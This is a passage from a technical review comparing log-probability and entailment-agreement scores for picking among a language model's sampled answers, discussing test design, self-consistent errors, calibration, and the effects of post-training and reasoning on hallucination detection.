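| TopicalChat | 59.3% | 41.0% |

FaithCritic flagged far fewer hallucinations than people did on two datasets and more on the third. These gaps are much larger than most of the differences between log-probability and agreement in Wan and colleagues' results. If FaithCritic's mistakes are unrelated to the two scores, the ranking of the two methods still holds, but nobody appears to have checked whether they are unrelated.

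### What a fair test would control

A fair test would apply both scores to the same sampled candidates and compare them with two simple rules, one that returns the shortest candidate and one that returns the candidate that copies most from the passage. If log-probability did no better than the copying rule, a developer could get the same benefit by counting the words each candidate shares with the passage.

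The analysis should then pair faithful and hallucinated replies to the same prompt that have similar length and density. Within-question discrimination (WQD), computed only on these pairs, would show whether either score detects more than length and copying. Matching discards many pairs, so the test needs more prompts than an ordinary comparison. Matching also removes any real benefit of copying, so the analysis should report results for unmatched pairs as well.

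People would be the safest graders, as long as they see the passage and don't know which score chose each reply. A large language model could label the replies that people don't grade, if it is neither the model that wrote the replies nor the NLI model that scored them. Researchers should check its error rate separately for replies chosen by log-probability and replies chosen by agreement. An overall error rate of 10% could mean 5% for one group and 15% for the other, a difference large enough to reverse a close result.

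If the two scores were tested on different prompts, a test would need roughly 1,400 human-labelled replies for each score to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as small as the one between 97.6% and 95.7% faithful replies. Using the same prompts for both scores reduces the work, because people only have to label the replies where the scores choose differently. They should also rate usefulness, since a reply that repeats the passage word for word can be faithful without answering the user's question.

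## Errors the model repeats and the effect of post-training

Neither score is built to catch a fluent false answer that the model repeats in most of its samples. Such an answer can score high on both log-probability and entailment agreement, even in a perfectly fair test. Newer models may be more prone to these errors than the small dialogue models in Wan and colleagues' experiment, because post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, tends to make a model's samples more alike.

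### When most samples share the error

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" four times and names Sydney in three of the answers. In this invented case, the NLI model gives an entailment probability of 0.95 to two answers that name the same city and 0.02 to two that don't:

| Candidate | Mean log-probability | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital is Canberra" | **−0.25** | 0.06 |
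| "It's Sydney" | −0.60 | **1.92** |
| "Sydney is the capital" | −0.70 | **1.92** |
| "Australia's capital city is Sydney" | −0.80 | **1.92** |

Ranking by agreement returns Sydney because the three false answers agree with one another, while ranking by mean log-probability returns Canberra. CoCoA picks the answer with the lowest product, so it also narrowly returns Sydney, with 0.216 for "It's Sydney" and 0.245 for the Canberra answer.

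The reverse also occurs: the false Memphis answer about Elvis Presley ranked first by log-probability but not by agreement. If "It's Sydney" had a mean of −0.20 here, it would rank first by both scores.

### How often models repeat a wrong answer

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent when the model makes it every time. To test for this, they take the greedy answer and 15 samples drawn at a temperature of 0.5. A wrong answer counts as a self-consistent error if an NLI model finds that all 16 answers mean the same thing, and as an inconsistent error otherwise.

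Across nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors on trivia and science questions fell sharply as model size increased, but the number of repeated (self-consistent) errors stayed about level or rose slightly. Repeated errors therefore make up a larger share of larger models' errors.

Tan and colleagues tested detection methods on two test sets for each model, one in which all the wrong answers were inconsistent errors and one in which all were self-consistent errors. The table shows AUROC averaged over both kinds of question and four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. P(True) is the model's own estimate that its answer is correct, and the classifiers are small neural networks trained on labelled answers.

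| Detection method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | 75.4% | 56.3% |
| Semantic entropy | 88.2% | 46.3% |
| P(True) | 78.8% | 66.4% |
| Classifier on the model's activations | 90.9% | 80.7% |
| Classifiers on two models' activations | 93.7% | 86.4% |

Of the three methods that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting inconsistent errors and the worst at detecting self-consistent ones. Some of that drop comes from how the test sets were chosen. In the self-consistent set, all the wrong answers come from questions where the samples agreed, while some of the correct answers come from questions where they varied, so a method that treats agreement as a sign of correctness is bound to do badly. Log-probability's ten-point lead on this set is partly a result of the same selection. Log-probability was also unreliable, with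 an AUROC of 45.7% for Qwen2.5 7B on science questions, which means that model's repeated errors tended to be slightly more probable than its correct answers.

No ranking score can fix a strictly self-consistent error, because every sample makes it. Ranking matters for errors that most samples share but at least one avoids, as in the Sydney example. Tan and colleagues don't report these errors separately.

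Their proposed remedy, the cross-model probe, brings in a second language model as a verifier. It reads the first model's answer, and a classifier trained on the verifier's activations estimates whether that answer is wrong. The final error score mixes this estimate with one from the first model:

error score = (1 − λ) × first model's estimate + λ × verifier's estimate

The weight λ comes from validation data. The method relies on low overlap between the two models' repeated errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. A larger verifier from a different family helped most. For Qwen2.5 7B's repeated errors on science questions, a 3-billion-parameter Llama verifier raised AUROC from 82.5% to 84.5%, and the 70-billion-parameter one raised it to 87.9%. The probe needs only one pass through the verifier, but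 it requires labelled answers and access to both models' activations. When it flags every candidate, the system still has to decline to answer or look the fact up.

### High agreement on hard exam questions

Agreement can mislead badly even with a well-known commercial model. For *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected 265,000 samples from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They drew 50 answers at a time to questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a maths competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Agreement here is the share of samples whose letter or number matches the most common answer, and doesn't involve entailment.

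Agreement always correlated positively with whether the majority answer was right, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. The full-size GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model, but its agreement was among the least informative about correctness. On GPQA, at least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of entries (an entry is one participant's 50 samples for one question), and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement entries. On the same questions, the smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of entries, and its majority answer was wrong in 36% of those. The larger model was more consistent but not more accurate overall, with majority answers right 48% of the time compared with 52% for the smaller model.

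The participants didn't record which versions of the models they used, so Ding repeated part of the comparison with fixed versions on 48 questions. The larger model's answers again agreed with each other more often, at the same accuracy of 48%. When Ding shuffled the answer options, GPT-4.1 mini's majority accuracy fell from 50% to 29%. This suggests that some of the agreement came from a bias toward certain letters rather than from the science, although 48 questions leave wide margins of error. Free-form answers don't have that problem. A few GPQA questions may also have wrong reference answers.

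The 48% figure is a reason to be cautious about using agreement to measure confidence. It is weaker evidence about ranking, because the audit didn't test whether log-probability would have picked a correct minority answer.

A smaller check in the same audit gives some reason to doubt that a second model will catch the first one's mistakes. GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them, about twice the number expected by chance. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on ten of the 14 questions they both got wrong. These counts are small, and two models are more likely to choose the same wrong answer when there are only three to choose from. Tan and colleagues' 9.6% comes from open questions and counts only errors that the second model also repeated every time. Still, models trained on similar text can pick up the same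 misconceptions.

### Why frequency tracks accuracy in base models

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation of why, despite these failures, how often a model gives an answer can indicate whether it is correct. They start with base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no post-training. They group a model's sampled answers by meaning and take the share of the largest group as its confidence. The model is calibrated over meanings if this confidence matches its accuracy, so that the most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where its share is 70%.

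Training a base model means minimising cross-entropy, the negative log of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on its favourite meaning but is right only 60% of the time on such questions. With all other meanings treated as one alternative, its average loss from choosing a meaning is

−(0.6 × log 0.7 + 0.4 × log 0.3) = 0.696

Lowering the model's confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. The model could do this by scaling down the probabilities of all wordings of its most probable meaning together, so the wording doesn't matter. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind can reduce its loss. They then assume that ordinary training finds the adjustments that are easy to learn.

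An adjustment is easier for some questions than for others. The model writes one token at a time, so to shift probability away from Sydney answers, it must be able to predict, before the first token, how likely it is to end up answering Sydney. That is plausible for a capital city but much less so for a long maths problem. This part of the argument is a conjecture with partial proofs, but the experiments support it. In more than 650 tests, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and 50 samples per question, base models, including the smallest, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence.

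Minimum Bayes risk, the rule behind the agreement score, assumes that the model's distribution over answers roughly matches the truth. This is true of base models on ordinary questions, so the agreement score has a better foundation than intuition alone. But a calibrated model still repeats some errors across samples, and of the majority answers it gives with 90% confidence, one in ten is wrong.

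The theory covers only questions that resemble the training text, and Nakkiran and colleagues wouldn't expect it to hold on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that semantic entropy computed with an NLI model reaches an AUROC of only 58% on TruthfulQA. Wrong answers were a little more varied than right ones, but not by enough to tell them apart reliably.

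### What preference training changes

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. This still minimises cross-entropy, so the argument for calibration survives. Preference training uses a different objective. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the model sees pairs of answers and learns to favour the preferred one, with the loss

−log σ(βΔ)

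Here σ is the logistic function, β is a positive constant, and Δ measures how much training has widened the gap in log-probability between the preferred answer and the rejected one. The loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so it favors a wider gap at every level of confidence, whether or not the model has learned the fact in question.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and the one with only supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated, but the one with DPO was much too confident.

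An overconfident model's samples vary less. *The Alignment Tax*, a 2026 study of post-trained models, found that all ten samples had the same meaning on 40% of TruthfulQA questions. On those questions, it reports an AUROC of exactly 50% for sampling-based detectors, as expected when every question gets the same score. Token entropy, which measures how spread out the model's probabilities are at each token, still reached 60.3%. It draws on the same information as log-probability, though the two measures differ. The loss of variety also depends on the training recipe. In one series of models, the share of questions with a single meaning rose from 0% in the base model to 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO. Tülu 3, a series trained differently, ended at 0.5%.

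*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B also repeats errors on questions about short passages, giving ten identical answers for about 12% of its hallucinations on the SQuAD dataset. The study addresses this with further training that rewards varied answers, so that answers disagree again when the model is uncertain.

Post-training also makes log-probability less reliable. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five pairs of base and post-trained models 22,267 factual questions. They counted the wrong answers with a typical token probability of at least 95%, or a mean log-probability of about −0.05 or higher. Post-training multiplied these confident errors by 10 to 35. For Mistral 7B, they rose from 97 to 1,366. When the researchers sampled ten more answers to each question that had produced a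 confident error, 68.4% of the errors came back unchanged. Semantic entropy's AUROC fell from 78% for base models to 51% for post-trained ones.

These figures call for caution because Mistral 7B is less accurate after post-training in one of the study's tables and more accurate in another. On the main table's counts, high-probability answers were still more likely to be correct after post-training. Mistral's answers above the 95% threshold were correct 75% of the time, compared with 31% for the rest. For the base model, the figures were 96% and 47%.

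Huang and colleagues also tried limiting how far DPO can widen the gap, which only someone who trains the model can do. After eight passes over the training data, Mistral 7B had 2,409 confident errors with standard DPO and 1,559 with the limited version.

### Overconfidence in a model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of post-training from the effect of the chat format. They tested six open-weight models on MMLU exam questions, using the probability of each answer letter as the model's confidence. Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average but widened the gap between confidence and accuracy by 13.1 points. Putting the question in the usual chat format added another 2.7 points to the gap.

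They then showed models a question with an answer and asked whether the answer was correct. P(True) was 15.8 points higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, at 7.6 points. Developers who use P(True) can reduce this bias by putting each candidate answer in the user's message.

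If the bias were the same for every candidate, it wouldn't change a ranking or the vote weights in CISC, but an uneven bias could. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured calibration, which doesn't show whether the bias is uneven.

### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

When models write out their reasoning, the frequency of an answer differs from its accuracy in a different way. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models became underconfident on school maths when they reasoned step by step. The correct answer was usually the most common one, though often by a small margin, so majority voting still worked well despite the poor calibration.

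In reasoning models the remaining errors tend to cluster. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, which can answer with reasoning switched on or off. Comparing each model with itself rules out differences in size or training data. The study drew eight answers to each problem in five sets of maths, science and general exam questions, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem coincide:

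C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong answers and n_a is how many of them are the answer a. If three of five wrong answers are 12 and the other two are 15, C is (6 + 2)/20, or 0.4.

C rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons. On MATH-500, it went from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model. Clustered errors are harder for a correct minority to outvote, but reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were correct, from 36.9% to 13.6%. Agreement remained a strong detector but became somewhat less informative. Outside MATH-500, its AUROC fell from 86.9% to 80.5% for the smaller model and from 89.3% to 83.0% for the larger one.

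Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, including by log-probability, across eight models and all five test sets. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases.

In the study's formula fitted to six signals, the log-probability of the final answer had a positive weight for the smaller Qwen3 model without reasoning (+0.129) and a negative one with reasoning (−0.176). For the larger model, the weight was negative in both modes. Althoubi takes the smaller model's change of sign to mean that, with reasoning, a more probable answer is more likely to be wrong, perhaps because the model has already committed to an answer during its reasoning. The evidence does not establish this, because each weight depends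 on the other five signals, including agreement, and log-probability on its own might still favour correct answers.

All of this concerns final answers that a program can match exactly. Althoubi used no NLI model and didn't test returning the most probable sample.

### Likelihood ranking improves slowly with scale

*Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that log-probability becomes a better ranking score as models improve. The researchers had a language model turn each option in 88,910 multiple-choice questions into a statement, such as "The capital of Australia is Canberra". They then ranked the statements by perplexity with 95 models of 0.1 to 104 billion parameters. This experiment is more relevant here than most detection experiments because it tests ranking among rival answers to the same question.

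Selecting the statement with the lowest perplexity became only gradually more accurate as model size increased, and instruction tuning made little difference. Accuracy when the models answered the question directly rose steeply and overtook the accuracy of selecting by perplexity. For most models, the top two statements had almost equal perplexities, so small differences in wording could determine which one was selected, even though the statements shared a template in 95% of a checked sample.

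The result doesn't carry over directly to sampled answers. Bondielli and colleagues scored statements that another model had written, without the question in context. When they scored answer options after the question in a preliminary test of 51 models, likelihood improved with scale about as much as direct answering did. Mean log-probability for sampled answers is also computed with the question in context, so it may improve in the same way. They excluded reasoning models. Their results still undermine the assumption that a more capable model automatically gives true sentences noticeably lower perplexity than false ones.

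### No direct test on current models

Post-training appears to hurt agreement scores more than log-probability scores when chat models answer short factual questions. In the detection experiments, agreement-based scores fell to about chance where token probabilities were still somewhat informative. But much of that loss comes from questions on which every sample means the same thing, where ranking the samples cannot change the factual answer. On reasoning problems with short final answers, Althoubi's results again favour agreement as the main signal.

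None of these studies ranked the same free-form answers by both mean log-probability and entailment agreement, so it is still unknown which score post-training weakens more as a ranking rule. Researchers could test this by computing within-question discrimination for both scores on the base and post-trained versions of one model. They would need extra questions, because those whose samples all mean the same thing drop out.
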